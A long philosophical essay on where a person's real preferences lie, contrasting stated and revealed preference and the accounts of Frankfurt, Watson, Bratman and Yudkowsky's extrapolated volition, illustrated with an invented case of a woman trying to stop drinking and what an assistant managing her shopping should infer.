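# Which part of a human mind holds a person's real preferences: the deliberative self, the final choice, or the mechanisms beneath

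## The question and the terms it uses

A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes that an observer attributes to a person. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, moral philosophers use them in accounts of what makes a life go well, and AI researchers use them as targets for machines that act on someone's behalf. These fields do not agree on what in a person makes the attribution true. Some theorists look to the person's considered judgment, some to the person's choices, and some to the underlying brain mechanisms. The disagreement matters because people often say they want one thing and do another, and because processes they cannot observe influence both.

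The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact, and it is subjective because it belongs to A, who can prefer X even if X is worse by every outside standard. It is comparative because liking wine becomes a preference only when A likes it better than something else, such as water. Beyond this, accounts of preference differ. Economists once held that a person prefers whatever yields more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and wanted social scientists to use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but people still disagree about whether "preference"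 names a state of mind or a pattern in behaviour.

### The case of Ana

Ana is an invented person. She says on each of 30 mornings that she wants to stop drinking, and she drinks on 20 of the 30 evenings. She once paid 40 dollars for an app that blocks alcohol deliveries. Her craving rises when she passes a particular shop, and she rates the pleasure of drinking at 3 out of 10.

An observer who goes by what Ana says will conclude that she always prefers abstaining to drinking, while one who goes by what she does in the evenings will conclude that she slightly prefers drinking. Her cravings suggest instead that the value she places on alcohol depends on which street she is walking down, so she may have no stable ranking. But buying the app was as much a choice as drinking is, and that choice fits what she says in the mornings. Her pleasure rating of three out of ten is odd on almost any reading,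 because it is low for something she does two nights in three.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and Ana says she wants to stop drinking. A *revealed preference* is the ranking an observer infers from a person's choices, and it depends on the rule used to infer it. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they ever pick X when Y is available. Ana has picked drinking over abstaining 20 times and abstaining over drinking 10 times, so each option is at least as good as the other, and the rule classes her as indifferent. That is hard to reconcile with the 40 dollars, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay to make one of the two options harder to get.

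AI researchers usually allow for noise instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common rule, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is utility, a number for how much the person values an outcome, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choosing c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choice is random at β = 0 and approaches always picking the best option as β grows without limit. Suppose Ana faces the same two options every evening and drinks twice as often as she abstains. Then β times the utility gap equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, in favour of drinking. Researchers apply the same formula to stated comparisons. If each morning's statement counts as a pick between stopping and carrying on, then Ana has picked stopping 30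 times out of 30, and the fit keeps improving as the gap in favour of stopping grows without limit. The estimated gap therefore has opposite signs depending on whether the formula is fitted to her evening choices or her morning statements.

The two rankings may not conflict, because they may compare different things. In the mornings Ana may be comparing a life with alcohol to a life without it, and in the evenings one drink to none. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that can cause him pain, with settings from 0 to 1000. He gets 10,000 dollars each time he advances it one setting, but he can never turn it back. Each setting hurts only negligibly more than the last, so each advance looks worth taking, but at the end he would gladly give up the fortune to return to zero. Ana's evenings may have a similar structure, though 30 days of data cannot establish it.

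### Conflict within a person

*Akrasia* is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition, which has three conditions: the agent does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Ana pours her drink intentionally. She has abstained on ten evenings, so she probably believes that she could do so again. The third condition is harder to establish, because it concerns what she judges while she is drinking, and all her statements come from the mornings. If by eight o'clock she thinks a drink is the best thing for her, she has changed her mind and is not akratic.

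Michael Bratman's example of Sam removes this doubt. Sam is deep into a bottle of wine with an early start the next day. When a friend challenges him, he says he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. If Ana would answer as Sam does, her evenings are akratic. Not everyone accepts that such cases occur as described. R. M. Hare held that a person who is able to do what they sincerely judge best will do it, so someone like Sam either cannot stop or is only repeating what other people think he ought to do. Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably abandoning a resolution, an intention formed to withstand inclinations one expects to feel later. Ana could then be weak-willed even on evenings when she has changed her mind, and buying a delivery blocker looks very much like part of a resolution.

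A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. Course notes from Pomona College on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay about persons and free will distinguish it from a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something. Ana's desire for a drink and her desire to stop drinking are both first-order. If she also wishes that the shop did not set off a craving, that wish is second-order. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when it is a desire that some first-order desire should actually move one to act. He illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand patients better, but does not want to take the drug. The app suggests that Ana has something close to a second-order volition, since it does nothing about her craving and only makes it harder for the craving to lead to a delivery.

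The *final choice* is the last selection in the mind that directs voluntary speech or movement, whatever influenced it. Ana makes a final choice both when she reaches for the bottle and when she says in the morning that she wants to stop. A *valuation system* is a process in the brain that assigns value to options and so influences choice. Ana's craving near the shop is a sign that such a system raises the value of alcohol when she sees the shop. The system does not determine her final choice, and she can walk past the shop with a strong craving and still go home sober.

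### Cause, welfare and want

What causes Ana's behaviour, what is good for her, and what she wants are easy to confuse. An account of the causes might include the shop, the craving, the time of day and years of similar evenings. Even if it covered every neuron, it would only list her craving and her resolve as two things that push her in different directions, without identifying either as what she wants.

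Ana's welfare is what is good for her, and a doctor could have a view on it without consulting her wishes. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes three main families of theory. In mental state theories, her welfare depends on how her life feels from the inside, so the 3 out of 10 would count. In objective list theories, it depends on goods such as health, education and friendship, whether or not she cares about them. In preference satisfaction theories, she is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Only this last family makes her welfare depend on her wants, and it can't be applied to Ana until someone has settled which of her wants are relevant.

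Welfare economics has often treated all this as a single matter. On the received view, as Fanciullo describes it in *On Sense and Preference*, people's preferences determine their choices, and satisfying those preferences makes them better off, so every choice benefits the chooser. Ana would then have gained from each of her 20 evenings of drinking, and also from paying to prevent them. Fanciullo argues that "preference" has two senses, and illustrates them with an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. One could naturally say either that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo calls the preference for wine genuine, because it reflects what attracts her, and the preference for water behavioural, because it reflects everything that disposes her to act.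 He ties genuine preference to welfare and behavioural preference to choice.

Hausman rejects defining welfare by preferences, and also rejects defining preferences by choices. Another reason to keep welfare, preference and choice separate is that people care about more than their own lives. They also act on concern for others, views about justice and commitments to tradition. Someone who prefers to suffer a harm in another person's place is not mistaken about what they want, but getting it still leaves them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be strongly linked to both welfare and choice at the same time.

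### Predicting a person and serving a person

Value learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from data so that a machine can act on them. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares), an early statement of the project, starts from the worry that a machine will act as programmed but the program will fit its makers' intentions badly. A machine that learned what to value might avoid this. A common method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that the behaviour would maximise or nearly maximise. The method therefore assumes that the person acts approximately optimally, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* calls a big limitation where people are still learning how to get what they want. The assumption also fits Ana poorly, for a different reason: in the mornings, she says that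 her evenings go wrong. People also care about much more than their actions can show, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, so a machine has to extrapolate from a small sample. A month of Ana's evenings contains nothing about what she wants for her friends or for her old age.

A machine that only predicts Ana can do without an answer to the question of what she wants. Take a delivery company that needs to know how much wine to stock. It can work from the 20 evenings in 30, adjust for her route past the shop, and forecast her orders tolerably well. Now compare two models of her. In one, Ana wants to drink and on a third of evenings does not get round to it. In the other, she wants to abstain and gives in on two evenings out of three. Both models forecast 20 evenings of drinking in 30, and the company has no reason to care which is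 right. (The ambiguity is a general one, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.)

An assistant that manages Ana's shopping must decide at seven in the evening whether to add a bottle to the order. Under the model in which she wants to drink, it should add the bottle, perhaps with a reminder for the evenings she would otherwise have missed. Under the model in which she wants to abstain, it should leave the bottle off and keep the blocker running. More data of the same kind will improve the forecast but won't settle this decision. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, objects that treating people as imperfect decision-makers gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part. A policy of doing as Ana wishes does not settle the decision either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes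 an AI that follows a person's instructions from one that follows their intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. Even an assistant that follows instructions needs a rule for which one counts if Ana asks at breakfast never to receive another bottle and then asks for one at seven.

Researchers often leave the matter open. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The figures are approximate, since pairs of readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined value. All 94 papers also cite at least one of four well-known papers on training AI from human feedback, a method that relies on preferences.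 This selection makes the high share for preferences unsurprising, but it is harder to explain the missing definitions that way.

### Six answers

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, surveyed what 22 AI safety authors had written about human values up to early 2019, and found that most of their theories were close to one of two extremes. "Internalist" theories hold that values are hidden inside the brain, while "behaviourist" theories hold that they appear only in behaviour. This division is too coarse for Ana's case, because her morning judgment and her craving are both inside her brain. A finer division gives six answers.

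The first answer is considered judgment, on which Ana's real preferences are the desires that her deliberative self, the part of her mind that reasons consciously and reports the result in words, endorses acting on after reflection. The second is idealised judgment, or what she would conclude with more knowledge and better thinking. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this her volition, as distinct from the decision she actually makes. Defenders of actual choice hold that her preference is whatever the final choice selects, whether she speaks or moves. Others identify her preferences with the values that her brain's valuation processes assign to drinking and its alternatives. On the whole-person view, Ana's unconscious goals and habits belong to her as fully as her conscious plans do, and no single part has a better claim to be the real Ana. The last answer is a compromise among the parts,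 in which an aggregation rule combines their demands into one action, for example by allowing her wine on Saturdays and keeping the blocker on for the rest of the week.

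## The reflective self as the owner of preferences

The case for considered judgment starts with the observation that someone may be unable to shake off the thought that the sun is about to explode without believing it. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, compares such thoughts to bodily spasms because they happen in a person's mind without being anything the person thinks. He holds that the same is true of some desires. A father who loves his son suddenly feels an urge to kill him, and the urge revolts him. Frankfurt grants that the father has this desire, but denies that he really wants to kill his son or has even a weak reason to do it.

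Some philosophers would say that the father has a weak reason to shoot, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt replies that a desire only raises the question of whether to accept it. If a person accepts the desire, it gets a place in his order of preferences, perhaps a very low one, but if he rejects it, it gets none, however strongly he still feels it. A dieter who turns down a cake gives up something he would have liked, whereas the father gives up nothing by not shooting. Anyone who counts every desire in proportion to its strength has to say that the father is making a small sacrifice. Avoiding that conclusion is probably the best single reason for letting reflection decide which desires count.

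People also act on the distinction. Ana paid 40 dollars to make her own craving harder to satisfy, and a helper who satisfied it because it was strong would undo what she had paid for. But her case is less clear than the father's, because she rates the pleasure of drinking at three out of ten and may well see some value in a glass of wine.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt first worked out the idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an essay about freedom that the philosopher Gary Watson later reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). The familiar account that people are free when they can do what they want has trouble with animals and addicts. An animal can run in whatever direction it wants, but we do not suppose that it has free will. An addict wants to take the drug, so taking it would count as free. Frankfurt needed to explain how people can act on a desire of their own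 and still act against their will.

Frankfurt begins by pointing out how little "A wants to X" conveys. It can be true when A feels nothing at the prospect of X, does not know that he wants it, also wants to refrain, or would rather die than do it. Frankfurt therefore uses "will" to mean only the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move him if he acted. This is different from an intention, since a student may firmly intend to work this evening but go out instead because his desire for company is stronger.

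A person has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be his will, meaning the desire that moves him to act. A student who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate must already have some desire to concentrate, but the doctor who is curious about craving may have no desire for the drug at all. A person with a second-order volition therefore takes sides among desires he already has, which Frankfurt calls identifying with one of them.

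Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same physiological condition and cannot resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Forming this volition makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" and withdraws him from the other desire, so he can meaningfully say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he has no second-order volition and does not care which desire prevails. Frankfurt does not call him neutral, since that would suggest that he finds both desires equally acceptable. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew his craving if it faded. Frankfurt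 concludes that he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped.

An observer who recorded only how often the willing and unwilling addicts took the drug, or only the chemistry of their addiction, could not tell them apart. But the unwilling addict would welcome a cure, while the willing addict would resist one. The theory that a person's real preferences are the desires they identify with explains this difference.

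Identification need not be moral or involve effort. Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and some people who want to be kind are kind without struggle or forethought. Intelligence is not enough for identification, because a wanton can reason very well about how to get the drug. The wanton is the least convincing of the three figures. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the objection that an adult with no second-order volitions would surely still be a person. A man who plans carefully and pays well for a drug also seems to prefer having it. Frankfurt's theory supports the narrower conclusion that nothing in such a man makes this preference more his own than a competing one.

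### Watson on valuing and desiring

A second-order desire is still a desire, and it is not obvious why it should settle a conflict between two others. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that a person could be a wanton about second-order desires too, having several and not caring which won. Adding them to a conflict then only increases the number of competitors. A third-order desire would raise the same difficulty, and so on without end, which is why this is called the regress objection.

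Frankfurt had anticipated the objection that the orders of desire could continue without end. He wrote in 1971 that when someone commits himself decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question about them arises. Watson found this unhelpful. He argued that if "decisive" means only that the person refuses to consider higher-order desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, then commitment matters more than the orders of desire.

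Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it, a distinction he traces to Plato. He explains it with the usual model of rational choice, in which a person assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weights the numbers by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. On the view Watson associates with David Hume, the person uses reason only to calculate, and the initial numbers come from the passions. On Plato's view, the person also uses reason to assign the numbers, because judging something to be good already means being motivated to pursue it. Hunger, lust and anger also motivate people, but they arise whether or not the person judges their objects to be good.

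Desires can therefore differ from values in two ways. A person may desire something and give it no value, like a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Or a person may value something a little but desire it a great deal. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One values sex but thinks a celibate life would fulfil him more, so he regards abstaining as a real but acceptable loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining. Ana might think of an evening's wine as a pleasure worth giving up, as the first man thinks of sex, or she might see no value in it, like the second.

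This division differs from the one between reason and appetite. Watson points out that people value many activities only because they have appetites, and would regard losing the appetite as a loss. Few people, for example, would welcome a tasteless capsule that nourished them and permanently removed hunger. Guilt, in turn, does not always reflect a person's values. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it yet, on reflection, see no reason to stay married. Watson classes her aversion with the appetites because it persists independently of her judgment. Ana's wish to stop drinking could be an aversion of this kind, and her 30 morning statements would sound much the same if it were.

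He defines a person's values as the principles and ends that the person would, when calm and not deceiving themselves, put forward as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values make up the person's *valuational system*, which combines with their factual beliefs to produce judgments about the best thing to do. The *motivational system* consists of whatever actually moves the person to act. The two systems must overlap considerably, because if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, that would be evidence that they didn't hold it. Ana's ten sober evenings and her purchase of the app are some evidence that she passes this test.

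Watson answers the regress by arguing that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Their answer then determines which desire they prefer to act on. A person can question any one of their values, but only by relying on others. Someone who rejected all of them at once would have no point of view from which to reject them, so the series of questions has a non-arbitrary end.

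Judgments of value may not always represent the person. Someone who stays up to finish a novel, while thinking it would be better to sleep, need not feel that something other than themselves is making them read.

### Bratman on plans and policies

Judgments of value also leave many choices open. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and cannot rank the two by their worth. Parents similarly give their own child's welfare more weight than they think it has from an impartial point of view. Michael Bratman wanted an account of what a person stands for that would cover such cases and still meet Watson's objection to Frankfurt. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected essays, *Structures of Agency*, describes the account he developed.

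Bratman starts from intentions. People form plans to organise their lives over time, and some plans are general policies, such as never lending money to relatives. A *self-governing policy* is a policy about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. The young man might adopt a policy of giving the Free French more weight than his mother's needs, without judging that they matter more. Ana might adopt a policy of giving no weight to a craving for wine. On Bratman's account, what a person really wants is what such policies support.

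The argument for giving policies this authority draws on a theory, going back to John Locke, that psychological links between earlier and later times make someone the same person. Ana's memory of last Tuesday refers to her as the person who was there. Her resolution on Monday to stay sober on Friday likewise refers to her as the person who will carry it out. Beliefs and desires may last just as long, but linking a person's past and future is not their characteristic function. Bratman infers that policies help to make someone the same person over time, and that when policies control desires, the person is in control. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) stresses that this requires no "little person in the head" who stands apart from the person's psychology and directs it.

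Bratman's distinction between managing oneself and governing oneself applies to Ana's app. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens' song. His strategy works, but while the sirens sing, the ropes hold him in place and he does not govern himself. If only the blocker keeps Ana sober on a Friday, she has managed her Friday self without governing herself on Friday. Her purchase of the app is still good evidence of the policy she held when she bought it.

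A policy does not bind a person in all circumstances. Bratman describes a law student who plans to specialise in criminal law and then learns something that gives him conclusive reason to switch to tort law, so persisting would be stubborn. Sartre's young man is different, because his reasons never clearly favour either option. If he decides to stay with his mother and later changes his mind, he governs himself at each moment but less fully over time than if he had kept to his decision. So when Ana drops her resolution at eight in the evening, it matters whether she has learned of a reason to drop it since breakfast or has only walked past the shop.

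Stability alone cannot give a plan authority. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, observes that an unwilling addict could also form steady intentions about money, suppliers and hiding places, and that these would not represent what he really wants. Bratman relies on policies about how much weight to give reasons partly to exclude such plans. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, raise a harder objection. If Ana has a policy of treating a desire as a reason but believes that it is no reason at all, the policy hardly makes the desire her own. If she cannot have the policy without believing that the desire gives her a reason, the policy amounts to the judgment of value that Watson had already described. Bratman could reply that the young man's policy goes beyond his judgments without contradicting them. This reply applies when a person's reasons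 are tied or nearly tied, and those may be the only cases in which policies add anything to judgments of value.

### Frankfurt's later replies to the regress

Frankfurt came to think that his first reply was obscure. To repair it, he introduced the notions of decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction, which Peeters lists in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe how he compares settling a conflict among desires to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures and checked the result several times could always check again, and she may one day have reason to revise the answer. But she decides that no more checking is warranted, and her decision is not arbitrary because she has grounds for confidence. If a person can settle a conflict among desires in the same way, it can be reasonable to stop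 without appealing to a still higher order of desire.

The comparison with checking a sum explains why it can be sensible to stop reflecting, but not why the desire a person stops at has authority. A sum has a correct answer, and repeated checking is evidence that one has found it. But Frankfurt does not think that the question of what a person should care about has a correct answer independent of what that person already cares about.

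A different kind of answer appeals to a person's satisfaction with their desires. In the version Sayre-McCord and Smith describe, a second-order desire counts if the person has no still higher-order aversion to it. This stops the regress because the absence of an aversion needs no further desire to support it. However, a person may lack any aversion because they are exhausted or have given up, and Frankfurt explicitly allows that people can accept their desires "in weary resignation". Suppose that after another ten years Ana is tired of struggling and no longer minds that she drinks. On this account, drinking would then be what she wants, even though nothing has made drinking seem better to her.

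Frankfurt's later work partly avoids this problem. He says that to care about something is to want to keep wanting it and to feel it as a lapse if the desire fades. Someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the urge. A resigned Ana might be just as content to lose her desire for wine, in which case she accepts the desire but does not care about it. Caring in this sense resembles Bratman's policies because it also connects a person's desires over time.

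But Frankfurt adds that people cannot choose everything they care about. Parents do not decide to love their children, and usually could not stop by deciding to. The chain of endorsement therefore ends in attachments that people already have when they begin to reflect. This weakens the claim that the deliberative self *creates* a person's preferences, but the deliberative self could still identify them by separating desires the person endorses from desires that merely occur. The regress objection succeeds against the idea that a desire has authority simply because it is of a higher order. Watson's values, Bratman's policies and Frankfurt's cares all avoid the objection because each has some further role in how a person judges or lives.

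### Upbringing and manipulation

Other people can shape endorsement as well as desire. Watson illustrated this objection with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state conditions its citizens to enjoy the lives it has assigned them. These citizens might want to have exactly the desires they act on. Watson admits in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own theory, since someone who can instil desires can presumably instil values. It seems to apply to Bratman's theory too, because thorough enough indoctrination could leave people with stable policies about what counts as a reason.

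Frankfurt accepts that a person's endorsement of a desire can count even if outside causes produced it. In the 1971 essay he considers a willing addict whom someone else has deliberately made into an addict, and says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment. Either flick would have been enough, so each person is fully responsible for the light's coming on. In 2005 he gave the underlying principle, that what matters is a person's present effort to define and manage himself, not how he came to be as he is. Nobody designs their own character from scratch, so if outside causes disqualified an endorsement, no one would have any endorsed desires.

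The reply works well against the crude form of the objection. Ana learned her ideal of sobriety from someone, perhaps her grandmother, and it is still hers. But the switches concern responsibility, and the fact that two people share responsibility for an act does not settle whether a third should help with it. Suppose a drinks company spent years persuading Ana that evenings without wine are wasted, until she wholeheartedly agreed. She might be fully responsible for her drinking, but an assistant that treated her new view as authoritative would still be carrying out the company's plan.

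One response is to add a condition about the history of a person's attitudes. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural theories such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, with the procedural theories of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, which also concern how the attitudes came about. A procedural theorist can say that the company bypassed Ana's ability to judge for herself, while her grandmother gave her something to judge. That line is hard to draw in general, since advertising, religion, schooling and friendship all mix reasons with pressure. One possible test is whether Ana would keep the view once she knew how she had acquired it. But this test depends on what she would endorse with better information rather than what she endorses now, so it belongs to a different theory of her preferences.

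Watson's distinction settles some cases without any appeal to how a preference arose. If the company has given Ana only a pang of regret on evenings when she doesn't drink, and she still judges it better to abstain, the pang has no authority, like the guilt about divorce. The distinction fails only when the influence changes the judgment itself. The reflective view must then accept the new judgment or look beyond the person's present state of mind.

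### Endorsement and what people report

The reflective view ties Ana's preferences to her endorsement, meaning her approval of a desire as one to act on. On this view, what she says on a given morning matters only as evidence of that endorsement.

Reports can go wrong in several ways. Ana may say she wants to stop because her sister is in the room. She may deceive herself, which Frankfurt thinks as easy about second-order desires as about first-order ones. She may be repeating a rule from childhood that she no longer believes. Her desire may also change her judgment for as long as it lasts. Watson describes desires that "color" what a person thinks good, so that the object seems worth having while the desire is present but not before or after. If Ana says at eight in the evening that a drink is a perfectly sensible idea, she may be sincere and still not be stating her values. She would probably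 regret the remark next morning, and Watson takes such regret as a mark of the phenomenon. (How accurately people can report their own motives is partly an experimental question.)

A person can also endorse a desire without reporting it. People often accept or reject their desires without noticing, and Frankfurt says these responses need not be especially thoughtful or even fully overt. If Ana regularly crosses the road to avoid the shop, she may have rejected the craving without putting it into words.

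The number of reports can mislead too. Suppose a woman who endorses stopping would say so on 90% of mornings, and a woman who does not would still say so on 60%, out of embarrassment. One statement then favours endorsement by a factor of 1.5. If each morning were independent evidence, 30 statements would favour it by 1.5 to the power of 30, or about 190,000. But if embarrassment works as a habit, so that a woman who says it once says it every day, all 30 statements together are no stronger evidence than the first. Her spending the 40 dollars may be better evidence than the last 29 statements, because she gave up something and had less reason to do it for show.

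### The model of Ana

On this view, a model of Ana needs two numbers for each of her desires: the desire's strength, which helps predict what she does, and the weight she gives it on reflection, which determines what she prefers. The weight is zero for a desire she rejects. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose her desire to stop has strength 4, her liking for the taste of wine has strength 1, and her craving has strength 5 when she has passed the shop and 2 when she has not. On evenings when she passes the shop, her desires to drink total 6 against 4, and she drinks. On other evenings they total 3 against 4, and she does not. If she passes the shop on 20 evenings out of 30, the model reproduces her pattern of drinking for the month. Now suppose that on reflection she gives the desire to stop a weight of 4, the taste of wine a weight of 1, and the craving no weight. Abstaining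 then beats drinking by 4 to 1 every evening, including the 20 on which she drinks. The taste keeps a small weight because she still sees some value in it, as the man who gave up sex with some regret still saw some value in sex.

A willing drinker could have the same strengths. If she gave a weight of 5 to the craving, 1 to the taste and 0 to the desire to stop, she would drink on the same 20 evenings and would prefer drinking on all 30. Only evidence about what each woman endorses can tell them apart. If Ana rejects her craving, an assistant should leave the bottle off the order. That doesn't settle whether it should also refuse if she asks for one at seven, because a person can want to stop drinking and still strongly object to a machine that overrules her. Her purchase suggests that she endorses obstacles to delivery, but it doesn't show that she endorses every obstacle the assistant could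 devise.

Sayre-McCord and Smith object that a model like this may describe the person Ana would like to be. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect, yet the desire may be so central to her that disowning it would be disingenuous. On their account, a desire is a person's own if it is robust, meaning it stays stable through new experience, information and reflection, whether or not she approves of it. The disowned part may even be the better one, as when Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps a runaway slave against his own judgment of what is right. Sayre-McCord and Smith allow that a hierarchical theory like Frankfurt's might still capture what a person *willingly* owns. A defender of the reflective view can therefore agree that the craving is characteristic of Ana, and include it at full strength in the half of the model that predicts her, while denying that being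 characteristic makes it count toward what she prefers.

Sometimes Ana has no considered view, which causes little trouble on small matters. Frankfurt describes identification as the default condition, in which people accept most of their desires without noticing. If Ana reaches for rye bread and has never thought about bread, the model can treat her liking for rye as endorsed until something suggests otherwise.

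The problem is more serious if Ana has reflected and remains divided. She might want to be a person who does not drink and also want to be a person who enjoys wine with her friends. Frankfurt says that someone with such an unresolved conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition at all, and Watson suspects that to have two sharply opposed standpoints is to have none. The model should then leave the options unranked rather than record a tie. A small discount on wine would give Ana enough reason to order it if she were indifferent, but it would not settle the choice if the options were unranked.

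An assistant can keep both options open and ask Ana. If she once had a settled policy and has learned nothing that counts against it, Bratman's account gives some reason to continue with it until she answers. But Ana may form her preference only by deciding how to answer, and the assistant's wording of the question may influence which preference she forms.

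## What a person would want with more knowledge and thought

A person can endorse a desire on reflection and still be mistaken about the facts behind it. Suppose Ana endorses her nightly glass of red wine because she believes it protects her heart, and would give it up if a doctor corrected her. On the reflective view, the wine is among her real preferences until the doctor corrects her. On the idealised view, her real preferences are the ones she would have if she knew more and thought for longer, so the wine was never among them. The idealised view also handles some cases of manipulation, since an opinion that a drinks company planted in Ana doesn't count if she would drop it on learning its source.

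In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) developed a version of this view as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. He wanted the AI to combine the wishes of all humanity, but he first worked out the idea for a single person, Fred. Many of its difficulties already appear in Fred's case.

### Fred and the two boxes

One of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, and that someone who knows where the diamond is and still hands him box A is not helping him. Yudkowsky describes Fred's mistake in four ways: Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, he will later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

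These descriptions agree for Fred, but they may not for Ana. She may well regret a drink the next morning, but she knows exactly what is in the bottle, and there may be nothing she could learn that would change her choice.

Learning the diamond's location would change Fred so little that people skip the extrapolation and say he wants box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might write different code depending on how those years went. Even so, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, although he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

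Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far such an extrapolation can be trusted:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

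He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. Ana's wish to stop drinking seems to lie at a short distance, since she states it every morning. But if half the ways her thinking might develop led to abstinence and half to moderate drinking, her volition would have a large spread. If she would resent the delivery blocker whenever it worked and resent not having it whenever she drank, her volition would be muddled.

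Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so someone has to define a procedure that takes in facts about Fred's mind and the world and produces an account of what he would want. Yudkowsky jokes that one could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which changes to Fred the procedure allows.

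### Fred's hatred of Steve

Yudkowsky's procedure changes Fred's factual beliefs and also makes him more like the person he wishes he were. To explain why, Yudkowsky first imagines that Fred has a repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred, even if one ignores the helper's own ethics.

In a harder version, Fred has consciously decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An observer who can inspect his mind finds that he also believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and this hope would deepen over the years even after he learned that such beings are a myth. The history of the decision shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation.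 A simulated Fred with less hatred rejects the plan and is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, and puts this conclusion at a medium distance. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see Fred's regret about Steve as similar to his regret about the box.

The two cases differ importantly, though, because the helper gives Fred a true belief in the first and takes away an emotion in the second. One could also simulate a Fred who keeps his hatred but loses his scruples, and that Fred might despise the earlier one as a coward. The best justification for ignoring this second simulation is that Fred wishes he did not hate but does not wish he had fewer scruples.

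Yudkowsky turns this into a rule that a person's volition should include only the desires the person would want included. The AI must therefore determine whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out his volition. The order matters if, for example, Fred's hatred has strength 9 and his principles have strength 4. The hatred would outweigh the principles if the AI counted both, but the AI removes the hatred first, so its strength makes no difference.

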